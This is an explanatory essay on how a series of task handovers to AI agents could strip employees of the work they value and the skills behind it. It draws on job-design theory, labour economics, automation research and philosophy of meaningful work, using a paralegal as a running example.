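# AI agents and the gradual loss of valued work in organisations

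## What it means for an organisation to hand its work to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little human input. Organisations now give agents tasks that employees used to do, such as writing code, drafting documents and answering customers. Much of the public debate is about how many jobs will disappear. A separate concern is the content of the jobs that remain. Each transfer of a task may be sensible on its own, but together they could leave employees without the work they found worth doing, or without the skill to take it back.

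### One job and its tasks

The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database breaks occupations down into tasks. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 923 occupations and 18,796 tasks. O\*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists 14 tasks for paralegals, who help lawyers prepare cases. They include preparing affidavits, drafting briefs and contracts, researching statutes and past decisions, summarising records, meeting clients, organising exhibits for trial, filing pleadings with the court and managing the attorneys' calendars.

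Suppose a law firm buys an agent and first has it manage the calendars, which nobody objects to. A few months later the agent also files pleadings, then requests and summarises records, then gathers the statutes and decisions for each case. By the end of the second year it writes the first draft of most affidavits and briefs. Each of these steps is a handover, meaning the transfer of all or most of a task from a person to an agent. The firm's paralegal keeps the same title and pay. She still meets clients and organises exhibits, but now she also reads the agent's drafts before a lawyer sees them.

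The official description of the job might not change either. One of the 14 tasks is to "prepare, edit, or review legal documents", which describes both a paralegal who writes briefs all day and one who only checks them. O\*NET OnLine gives 376,200 paralegals and legal assistants in 2024 and projects little or no change by 2034, but employment could stay level under almost any division of the 14 tasks between people and machines.

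### Agents, automation and augmentation

Researchers usually describe agents by degree, because there is no sharp line between an agent and an ordinary chatbot. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, uses three properties:

- Autonomy is the ability to finish a task without outside direction, such as follow-up prompts. It depends on how someone has configured the system.
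- Goal complexity is the ability to break a high-level objective into steps and adapt the plan along the way. It depends on the underlying model and its memory.
- The action space is the range of things the agent can do, and its tools determine this. An agent can read a firm's shared drive only if somebody has connected it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, tests for goal complexity by requiring that a system reliably make at least three tool calls by itself when given a general description of the task instead of step-by-step instructions.

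An employer has a say in two of these properties. The firm in the example can require the paralegal's approval at every step or at none, and it can choose whether to connect the agent to the court's filing system. Even when the model is the same, management therefore partly decides how much of a task people still do.

The two ends of that choice are usually called automation and augmentation. Ranjit and colleagues use "automation" to mean that AI does a task from end to end with minimal or no human involvement, and "augmentation" to mean that AI supports the work while people keep primary responsibility and the authority to decide. (They use "AI exposure" for tasks that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them.) They note that other researchers dispute whether the first two can be clearly separated, and the paralegal shows why. If she signs off every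 draft, she keeps the responsibility, so the arrangement counts as augmentation even though she no longer writes. If she liked the writing, she has lost it under either label, so a finding that a company "augments" its staff is not enough to show what work they still have.

### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents can now complete many substantial pieces of office work, but they do so unevenly. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real freelance projects that took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular tasks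 of their own research institute, Epoch AI, including graphic design and the planning of research projects. The best two earned 65% of the marks on average. Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two named in the title, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges the new model to be close to most human experts on most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly explains that an agent's ability to handle a tidy eight-hour software task does not mean it can do every job, since most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Such agents can take over one task after another while a person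 stays in the post to do the rest.

### Losing a job, losing a skill, losing the part one values

People often discuss these losses as if they were one thing. They can come apart completely.

If the law firm dismisses its paralegal and she finds the same kind of work at a smaller practice that does not use agents, she has lost a job, but she still does legal research and keeps her skill at it.

Now take a colleague who never liked working out filing deadlines. The agent does it for him, and two years later he can no longer do it reliably by hand. He has lost a skill, but he is still employed and does not miss the task. He may not notice the loss until the system fails.

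IESE Insight's *How to preserve the meaning of work in the digital era*, an article in a business school's magazine, illustrates the loss of valued work with Maya, a copywriter at a marketing agency who loved inventing slogans and the variety of her assignments. She now spends most of her time checking a machine's creative output. She still has a job and, at least at first, can still write a slogan. The article also describes Jay, a delivery driver who liked choosing his own hours and platforms but now accepts work at all hours for fear of missing out. Jay still drives, but he has lost control over when and for whom, which means that people can lose valued work even when they keep the central task of their job.

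Valued work here means the tasks people want to keep doing because of the skill, freedom, purpose or human contact they involve. These tasks vary from person to person. Someone who hates deadlines might work beside a colleague who takes pride in never missing one.

The losses can lead to one another. After three years of checking, Maya may write worse than she did, and a less skilled employee is easier to replace. Writers use "deskilling" both for a fall in the skill a job requires and for a fall in the worker's own skill, which makes this harder to follow. Maya's job required less skill as soon as the machine took over the copy, but her own ability had not yet changed. Testing her without the machine would show whether it declines later, and how fast. Payroll data would show whether she lost her job, but neither the data nor the test would show that she no longer enjoys her mornings.

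### Measuring what a job offers

Psychologists and philosophers mostly study that last kind of loss through the idea of meaningful work. Bankins and Formosa (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work*, define it as the perception that one's work has worth, significance or a higher purpose. They divide it into five dimensions: doing a whole piece of work rather than a fragment, using and developing skills, benefiting others, having autonomy, and belonging to a group. Much of that list comes from the job characteristics model, an older theory that is still the standard way to describe how a job's design affects the person doing it.

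Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, describe any job by five characteristics:

- Skill variety: how many different activities and skills the work requires.
- Task identity: whether the person completes a whole, identifiable piece of work with a visible outcome.
- Task significance: how much the work affects other people's lives or work. Workers who tighten nuts on aircraft brakes are likelier to find their job meaningful than workers who fill boxes with paper clips, even if the skill involved is similar.
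- Autonomy: how much freedom and discretion the person has in scheduling the work and choosing the procedures.
- Feedback: how far doing the work gives direct and clear information about how well one is doing it.

In the model, variety, identity and significance make people experience the work as meaningful. Autonomy makes them feel responsible for the results, and feedback tells them what the results are. Motivation from within is highest when all of these are present, because people then learn that they have personally done well at something they care about. Hackman and Oldham combine the ratings into a Motivating Potential Score:

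Score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

*Motivational Principles as Applied to Supervision*, a textbook chapter, prints a classroom version that rates each characteristic from 1 to 5, which gives a score between 1 and 125. The ratings below, for the paralegal before and after her firm's handovers, are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 4 | 2 |
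| Task identity | 4 | 2 |
| Task significance | 4 | 4 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 2 |
| Feedback | 4 | 3 |
| Motivating Potential Score | 64 | 16 |

Variety falls because she no longer does research or drafting, and identity falls because she joins each document halfway through. Significance is unchanged because the cases matter to the clients as much as before. Autonomy falls because she decides less about how to build a document, and feedback falls because the lawyers' comments now concern drafts she did not write. Before the handovers, the score is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Afterwards, the mean of the first three ratings is 2.67, so the score is 2.67 × 2 × 3 = 16.

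The average of the five ratings has dropped by about a third, from 4 to 2.6, but the score has dropped by three quarters because multiplication compounds several moderate losses. Multiplication also makes autonomy and feedback count for more than the other three ratings. If only variety had fallen from 4 to 2, the score would be about 53, compared with 32 if only autonomy had fallen by the same amount. A job with little variety can still score well if it is significant and complete, but a job with almost no autonomy or almost no feedback scores low whatever else it offers. The score can also rise. If the firm had handed over only the calendars and the filing, and let the paralegal decide how to spend the freed hours, her autonomy might have risen to 5 and the score to 80.

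Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. The multiplied score correlated with internal motivation at 0.46, but simply adding the five ratings did slightly better, at 0.51, and they concluded that the data did not favour their formula over simpler ones. Autonomy and feedback, which the formula weights more heavily, had median individual correlations with motivation of 0.31 and 0.35, similar to 0.34 for skill variety. The evidence therefore supports the list of characteristics much better than it supports the extra weight on two of them, and the fall from 64 to 16 probably makes the paralegal's loss look too precise and perhaps too large.

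People with a weak desire for growth at work responded positively to rich jobs, but less so than people with a strong one, so one employee may lose much more than another from the same handover. The correlation between a job's score and supervisors' ratings of performance was modest, at 0.24, so a firm could lower the score without seeing much change in output.

The model also leaves out human contact. Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson (2007), in *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features*, later pooled the research on work design in a framework that includes the social side of work, which Bankins and Formosa's dimension of belonging also covers. If the agent's drafting gives the paralegal twice as long with clients, a score built on the five characteristics may miss the best thing about her new job.

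### Work that feels meaningful and work that is

Hackman and Oldham relied on employees' reports about their own jobs. Researchers who watched each job for an hour or two gave similar ratings, so the reports were not arbitrary. But they describe how a job looks to the person doing it, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to make work meaningful. According to *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that meaningful work depends on how the worker feels about it, some that it depends on the qualities of the work or its products, and some that it depends on both. Bankins and Formosa adopt the combined view, following the philosopher Susan Wolf, who distinguishes between experiencing your work as meaningful and its actually being meaningful.

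The standard example of meaningless work is the task of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll the same rock up a hill for ever. Albert Camus imagined him finding a form of happiness in it. Anyone who thinks the work is still pointless accepts that the meaning of work depends on more than how the worker feels about it.

Both mismatches could arise when people work with AI agents. One employee might take pride in approving documents that the system would have sent out anyway. Another might be bored by checking deadlines, yet catch an error that would have lost a client the case. The first job would score higher than the second on a questionnaire. An employer could therefore raise survey scores by making approval feel more important, without giving anyone more to decide. That would not be an improvement according to the accounts that the Stanford entry calls broadly Kantian, which tie meaning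 to exercising independent judgement.

### Seeing a change that takes years

No single method can follow all of this over the years it may take. Researchers can use theory to work out which handovers would be expected to cause harm and how one effect might contribute to another. For example, *The impacts of generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* (2026) describes a shift in creative practice from creation to curation, with possible gains and losses, and argues that these can reinforce or compensate for one another. Researchers can use such reasoning to decide what to look for, but not to measure how often it happens.

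Case studies can follow one workplace through a series of handovers and establish who decided what, and in which order. For cases from earlier waves of automation, the outcome is already known. However, it is hard to tell whether another workplace would have gone the same way. Experiments are much better at establishing cause and effect, because researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI. But an experiment lasting an afternoon, or even a month, cannot show how five years of checking drafts affects someone.

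Surveys reach many occupations at once and are the most direct way to learn which tasks people want to keep. A single survey covers only one point in time, but asking the same questions for decades can reveal a trend, as when Wood (2011) pooled 35 years of ratings of Hackman and Oldham's five job characteristics. Even then, people may judge their work against what they have become used to, and those who minded a change most may have left before the next survey.

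Usage records show what people gave to an AI system and when, without relying on memory. They can cover millions of interactions and reveal a gradual shift from the AI helping with a task to the AI doing it. They do not record whether the people who used to do the task wanted to keep it or could still do it, so researchers have to go back to those people to find out.

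## How a series of reasonable handovers could leave people without the work they value

The law firm in the earlier example never decided to stop its paralegal from drafting. It decided about calendars, then filings, then records, and each time it had a good reason. The argument that such a sequence can end badly does not require anyone to want that result, unlike Harry Braverman's thesis that managers break up skilled work in order to control it. It has five premises:

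1. Organisations hand over tasks one at a time and judge each handover by what it saves on that task.
2. Some of the tasks they hand over are tasks people value.
3. The freed time goes mostly to checking and other leftover work, not to other valued tasks.
4. Neither wages nor the threat of resignations makes organisations count what their employees lose.
5. Employees lose a skill once they stop practising it, which makes the handovers hard to reverse.

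If all five are true, employees can lose much of their valued work and have little chance of getting it back. But if employers had to pay for what employees lose, they would stop earlier, and if skills came back quickly, a firm that had gone too far could change course. (Whether the loss is a harm when the work still gets done is a separate question.)

### A worked example

In an invented example, an employee works 40 hours a week. She spends 10 hours on data entry, which she does not value. She values the other 30 hours, which she spends on drafting (12), solving problems (8) and working with clients (10). Her firm then makes three handovers.

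| | Data entry | Drafting | Problem-solving | Clients | Checking | Valued hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| After handing over data entry | 0 | 22 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| After handing over drafting | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 22 | 18 |
| After handing over problem-solving | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

After the first handover she uses the freed time to draft more, and her whole week is work she values. If surveyed then, she would say that AI had improved her job, and she would be right. Then the agent takes over drafting, including the ten hours she has just gained, and she checks its output instead. By the end she spends three quarters of her week checking.

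The firm has a reason for each handover. Suppose an employee takes two hours to write a document and half an hour to check one drafted by an AI agent. In 22 hours, she can write 11 documents or check 44.

Suppose instead that after the drafting handover the firm lets her spend half of the 22 hours with clients. She checks for the other 11 hours, which covers 22 documents, still twice as many as she used to write. She has 8 hours of problem-solving and 21 with clients, so 29 valued hours, one fewer than at the start. If the firm then hands over problem-solving and lets her spend half of those 8 hours with clients too, she ends with 25 valued hours. She ended with 10 in the earlier version, although the agent does the same tasks in both.

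The count gives an hour with clients the same value as an hour of drafting, but someone who took the job to write would dispute that. It also gives no value to checking, so an employee who enjoys finding mistakes would lose much less than it shows.

### Premise 1: handovers come one at a time

Large organisations do seem to work this way. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for risk managers, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write that business units naturally automate their own areas independently and can replace existing processes with agents step by step. That is a general description, not a survey of firms. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, applies the same idea to individuals, noting that each act of delegation may be reasonable and even efficient while together they erode the skill.

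However, one handover can change the reasons for making the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step, or the AI can do it and a person checks the result. The AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, and a person then checks only the final output, so checking a long chain takes no more work than checking a short one.

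Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee produces a report by gathering figures, choosing an argument and writing the text. Choosing the argument takes her 20 minutes, and checking one chosen by an agent would take 25, so if this were the only step, she should keep it. But suppose the agent already gathers the figures and writes the text. If she still chooses the argument, she spends 65 minutes on the report: 15 checking the figures, 20 choosing the argument and 30 checking the text. If the agent does all three steps, she spends 30 minutes checking the finished report, plus perhaps 10 on average because the longer chain fails more often. The firm therefore saves 25 minutes by giving the agent the one step that took her less time to do than to check, and quite possibly the one she liked best.

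Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining O\*NET tasks with Anthropic's records of what people use AI for. Tasks done by AI formed unbroken runs far more often than expected by chance. AI was also more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it did the neighbouring steps. O\*NET does not list tasks in the order people perform them, so the researchers had a language model sort them. They found the same pattern in business processes that practitioners had documented. The results fit the theory, but they do not show that any firm gave AI a step for this reason despite an employee's advantage at it.

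The same theory also suggests that the loss may not be gradual. Improvements in AI may change little until it is reliable enough to complete a long chain of steps, at which point the firm hands over several steps together. Employees would find this easier to notice, and perhaps to contest, than a new handover every few months.

### Premise 2: some of the tasks are ones people value

If agents took only data entry, the worked example would stop at 40 valued hours. But when Ranjit and colleagues asked workers about 171 tasks, workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI more strongly with creativity, positive feelings and autonomy, and the least exposed with relationships and in-person contact. This differs from the usual expectation that automation starts with routine work, much of which most people would be glad to lose. A task can be exposed to AI without being handed over to it, but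 the pattern suggests that people who took a job to make things have more to fear from the next handover than people who took it for the company of others.

This premise is probably the easiest to accept, because it requires only that people stop doing some of the tasks they value. How much they lose depends on what they do instead.

### Premise 3: the freed time does not go to other valued tasks

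There is some evidence against this premise. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) includes a model in which AI takes over drudgery and workers move the time to more fulfilling tasks, so they gain even if output stays flat. The paper also finds that, among AI users, those who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction. This is a correlation in self-reported data, and people who like their work may also be better at finding uses for AI. The model also assumes that workers control the time they save. An employer who notices that a document now takes half an hour can raise the quota, and workers then lose control of that time.

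A broader objection is that technology creates new work. The standard account comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*. Imagine all the tasks needed for production on a line from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks up to a point I and people do the rest. Three effects then determine what happens to the demand for labour:

- Automation raises I, so people do fewer of the existing tasks. This is the displacement effect.
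- Cheaper production raises demand for the tasks people still do. This is the productivity effect.
- New tasks in which people have an advantage raise N. This is the reinstatement effect.

In the simplest version, people's share of the tasks is N − I. If N is 1 and I is 0.4, people do 60% of the tasks. If automation raises I to 0.5, their share falls to 50%. New tasks that raise N to 1.1 bring it back to 60%. But reinstatement is not automatic. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

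The model describes how much work there is for people, not whether they like it. Checking an agent's drafts also counts as a new task. In the worked example, it fills 30 hours and keeps the employee fully employed, so displacement and reinstatement balance exactly even though her valued hours fall from 30 to 10. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, finding that new work creates new areas of expertise that command higher pay. If that continues, some people will get interesting jobs that do not exist yet, but they may not be the people who lost their drafting work.

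*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models what happens within an occupation when machines take over some of its tasks. The model has two main assumptions. The first is that anyone who can do a demanding task can also do the easier ones, but not the reverse. The second is that each worker must be able to do every task in the occupation that machines have not taken. The effect of automation therefore depends on which tasks machines take. If they take the tasks that require the least expertise, the remaining job is more demanding, fewer people qualify for it and wages rise. If they take the expert tasks, more people qualify and wages fall, but employment can grow.

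They illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks mainly lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018 their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

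To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and rated how much expertise each task required by how rare and specialised its wording was. Across 303 occupations, relative wages fell in those that lost expert tasks and rose in those that lost inexpert ones, while employment moved the opposite way. Separately, occupations whose total number of tasks fell also shrank. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in the number of accounting clerks, which is that each clerk became more productive while firms needed only a limited amount of accounting.

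In the worked example, handing over data entry makes the job more expert, and handing over drafting probably makes it less expert. Inventory clerks lost their most skilled tasks, yet their numbers grew, which is close to what we would expect from the argument. But expert work and valued work are not the same. Autor and Thompson class greeting customers as a generic task that almost anyone can do, yet for some employees it is the best part of the day. The number of accounting clerks fell by half a million, although those who remained may have had better jobs.

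### Premise 4: wages do not make the firm count the loss

Suppose a firm would save $200 a month by handing one employee's drafting to an AI agent, and she would give up $300 a month in take-home pay to keep the task. If her pay stays the same, the firm gains $200 a month from the handover, so it goes ahead, even though the two together are $100 worse off. This is an overshoot, because she loses more than the firm saves. If she would give up only $150 to keep the task, the two together would gain $50, and the firm could compensate her in full and still come out ahead. That handover would not be an overshoot, even though it would take away work she values.

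Economists have long replied to this that a competitive labour market makes firms compensate workers for unpleasant conditions. *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025) sets out a simple model in which workers care about the whole job, including the wage, the benefits and whether the work is fun or meaningful, and a firm has to offer a package as good as they could get elsewhere. If the firm takes away a task worth $300 to an employee, it must raise her take-home pay by $300 or lose her. If handing over the drafting would save only $200, the firm leaves it with her. Mas gives the example of an ergonomic chair. In this model, an employer buys a chair that is $200 cheaper only if the worker would not have given up $200 for the better one.

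Taxes strengthen the reply. People pay tax on their wages but not on their enjoyment of work, so at a tax rate of 25%, the firm would have to raise her gross pay by $400 to replace enjoyment she values at $300.

The reply depends on conditions that often don't hold, above all that workers can easily leave. Finding a job takes time, a town may have only two law firms, and both may have bought the same agent. If leaving would cost the employee more than the $300 she has lost, she stays and the firm keeps its $200. Mas reads the evidence as showing that labour markets are not perfectly competitive. For example, jobs with better conditions tend to pay more, whereas a simple trade-off between pay and conditions would make them pay less. But workers still have some power. In US data, 40% of job-to-job moves are to lower-paying firms, so many people do seem to leave for reasons other than pay.

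Another difficulty is that a firm usually sets up one workflow for a whole team. Mas shows that an efficient firm compares the cost of something employees share with the total they would pay for it. Suppose a handover saves $2,000 across ten people. Four would each give up $600 to prevent it, and six do not care. Keeping the task is worth $2,400 to the team, so the handover destroys $400 of value. But if the four leave and the firm can easily replace them with people like the six, it never has to raise pay to make up for the lost task.

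The reply also assumes that people know what they are giving up. An employee who accepted a job three years ago could not have negotiated over an agent that did not exist. The value of a task also depends on what else is left. Mas warns that what workers would pay at one point is a poor guide to what they would pay at another. Giving up eight hours of valued work might seem minor to someone who has 40, but it is almost half of what they have once they are down to 18. A firm that asks its staff once, before the first handover, will probably underestimate how much they lose over the whole series.

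Researchers cannot settle the matter just by checking whether pay rose after a handover. A firm might instead compensate people with better shifts or benefits. This is one of several reasons why estimates of such pay differences have had persistent credibility problems, as Lavetti (2023) explains in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*. Pay might even fall. Autor and Thompson's model implies that an employee becomes easier to replace when the valued task she loses is also the expert one, so she could lose some of her wage as well as the drafting.

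This differs from the over-automation in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which concerns the number of jobs. In that model, a firm gets the full saving from replacing its workers but bears only part of the resulting fall in consumer demand. The wage problem could arise without any dismissals.

### Premise 5: lost practice makes a handover hard to reverse

The classic account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates AI agents and concerns industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where people oversee automatic controls. Bainbridge argues that the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate as much of the operator's role as possible. But the designer cannot automate everything, and the operator gets whatever is left, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody planned as a job.

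The work left to people usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can adjust an industrial plant smoothly with very few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills decline without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the controls may have become a novice again. The operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than running it normally.

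Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, not from lectures. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a manual shift to get a feel for it, which someone who has to take over suddenly cannot do.

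Watching an automated system is hard. Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asked the operator to check those decisions. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

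The resulting job is boring and carries heavy responsibility, but gives people no chance to develop the abilities that the responsibility requires. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practise.

The loss of skill carries over to offices better than the rest. A paralegal checking a brief can usually take an hour, read it twice and look up the cases, so she doesn't face an emergency or a half-hour limit on watching a dial. But she may still lose the ability to judge a legal argument if she never builds one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the same risk with agents, where people could stay accountable for results while losing the hands-on experience they need to deal with serious failures.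 The tasks beginners learn from are also among the most likely to go to agents first. If a firm wants to take drafting back in five years, its older staff may be out of practice and its younger staff may never have learned how to do it.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could trap people. In the model, each person has a skill between 0 and 1. People who work without AI earn an amount equal to their skill, and people who use AI earn a fixed benefit, b. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI. People occasionally compare their results with a colleague's, and are more likely to copy the colleague if the colleague's results are better.

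Experts already earn 1 working independently, so they adopt AI only if b, what they would earn by relying on it, is above 1. But once everyone relies on AI, they return to independent work only if b falls below 0.32, with the model's standard settings. This is because anyone who tries to go back starts with almost no skill, earns less than the people still using AI and will probably give up before recovering. Suppose AI is cheap for a while, b reaches 1.1 and everybody switches. If the price then rises and b falls to 0.8, they all stay with AI, even though each would be better off as an expert earning 1. The threshold for returning depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget. If people both learned and forgot twice as fast, it would rise from 0.32 to 0.49.

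The model proves that such a trap is possible, but it doesn't show that any profession is in one. It assumes that the quality of AI-assisted work does not depend on the user's skill and that people copy one another without looking ahead. A firm, however, can look ahead and pay people while they relearn.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who delegates more whenever AI-assisted work appears to beat independent work. Small differences at the start can then lead to lasting high or low skill, and a more capable AI can widen the range of starting points that end in low skill. If the share of delegated work is fixed, skill settles at the same level wherever the person began. A firm might therefore avoid lasting low skill by deciding in advance how much drafting people will keep, provided that share is large enough to sustain the skill the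 firm wants.

Other remedies are just as easy to describe. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of every shift, and *AI as Teammate* considers lost skill straightforward to restore in principle, by bringing back the practice. The obstacle is the employer's incentive. In the model of *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), practice lowers current output for workers who are less capable than the AI but raises their skill and future earning capacity. The employer loses output now, and the employee may take the added skill to a competitor. The firm therefore has a reason to provide less practice than it and its employees would jointly want, much as it had a reason to overshoot on the $200.

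### The society-wide version

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends similar reasoning from organisations to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If AI replaces people throughout these systems, both kinds of influence weaken, and AI may also follow existing harmful incentives more effectively than people did. A loss of influence in one system can then spread to others, as when companies use their economic power to shape policy. The paper concludes that humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes without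 any AI seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but lose influence over the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The well-paid employee who approves drafts all day is closer to relative disempowerment. Two of the pressures the researchers describe also operate inside firms. Competition penalises companies that insist on strict human oversight. People also stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A law firm could stop training its juniors to draft years before an agent drafts well, and then need the agent because nobody else can do it.

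*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while important tasks still required people, governments and companies would continue to depend on them. This objection is weaker against the argument about organisations, because an agent only needs to draft adequately to take over the work in a drafting job.

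Another objection is that governments can change the rules for every competitor at once, so firms that keep people involved need not lose to those that do not. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) studies how policy could direct innovation to benefit workers. It finds that as labour loses economic value, the best policy relies more on redistribution, and efforts to steer technology focus increasingly on human well-being instead of productivity. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the same companies will lobby against such policies, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The two sides disagree largely about whether people can keep political power once the economy no longer needs their work.

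A firm is different, because the partners who handed over the drafting still have the authority to give it back to employees, though they may lack people who can do it or a reason to pay for it. Evidence that employees have lost valued work is therefore weak evidence that humanity is losing control of its institutions. An organisation's jobs could lose all their valued work even if Kulveit and colleagues are wrong about everything else.

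## Whether it is a loss if the work still gets done

Suppose the agent's briefs are as good as the paralegal's were, clients pay less for them, and she still earns the same. Anyone who thinks work matters only for its products and pay would say nobody has lost anything. Philosophers who disagree have to explain what she has lost and why it should weigh against the clients' savings.

### The achievement gap

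In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that automation creates "achievement gaps", places where people can no longer achieve something through their work although they once could. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, sets out their argument before criticising it. How much of an achievement something is depends on four things:

- the value of the output
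- the person's causal part in producing it
- what the person's commitment to it cost, for example in effort or time
- how voluntary the person's actions were

Achievement is one of the things that make work meaningful. Automation tends to reduce achievement, so it tends to make work less meaningful.

The paralegal's brief used to meet all four conditions. It could help a client win, the argument in it was hers, it took two hours of effort and years of training, and she had chosen the job. The causal condition also covers competence, since finding the right precedent by luck is not much of an achievement. After the handover, only the voluntary condition is met as before. The brief is worth just as much, but her output is now an approval, which took half an hour and may have changed nothing.

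The condition that an achievement must take effort needs qualifying. Data entry takes effort, but nobody loses an achievement when an agent takes it over. Someone made to write briefs by candlelight would have to work harder, but the briefs would not be better achievements. Presumably only effort that uses an ability matters, so the argument applies much more to some handovers than to others.

Checking can also be an achievement. In the earlier example, an employee could either write 11 documents or check 44 in 22 hours a week. Suppose four of the 44 contain an error that would have lost a case, and she finds them all. She has arguably achieved more that week than she did by writing. But if the agent improves until only one document in 440 has such an error, she will catch one every ten weeks on average, while reading for just as many hours. Checking therefore offers less chance of achievement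 as agents improve, even if she remains responsible for every document.

Danaher and Nyholm present the achievement gap as the reverse of the "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and it is unclear whom to blame. Tigard's reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, disputes the comparison but accepts that automation threatens achievement at work, so the disagreement is mostly about how to classify the problem.

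Scripter makes a more damaging objection. The weak version of the thesis is that automation removes some of the jobs and tasks in which people can achieve things, and the strong version is that it removes more of them than it creates. Scripter argues that Danaher and Nyholm have not established the strong version.

The objection works against a claim about the whole economy, but it is less effective against the paralegal's complaint. If her firm hires two people to design workflows for its agents, the office may offer as much achievement in total as before, and she may get none of it. She needs to show only that the weak version is true and that her own new tasks are worse.

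Scripter also thinks the argument misdescribes some workers. Danaher and Nyholm mention warehouse workers who follow a route planned by an algorithm and dare not second-guess it. Scripter thinks people who become subservient to a machine in this way have lost autonomy more than achievement. This distinction affects the remedy, because letting the workers choose their own routes would give them back some control even if collecting parcels was never much of an achievement.

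### What each kind of deployment leaves people to do

Achievement is only one part of meaningful work. Bankins and Formosa consider five dimensions of meaningful work and sort uses of AI by what people do afterwards. AI can replace people in some tasks, give them new work tending the AI, or amplify what they already do. Bankins and Formosa divide tending into "managing the machine", which is varied and skilled, and "minding the machine", which is repetitive and fragmented.

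| Deployment | Example | Likely effect on the person's work |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing simple tasks | AI collates information for meetings | Neutral or better |
| Replacing complex tasks | AI shortlists job applicants | Worse, unless comparable work takes their place |
| Managing the machine | A person trains the AI and explains its output to others | More variety and skill, but often more distance from the people served |
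| Minding the machine | A person labels data or checks image recognition | Worse on almost every dimension |
| Amplifying | AI advises an emergency operator during a call | Mostly better |

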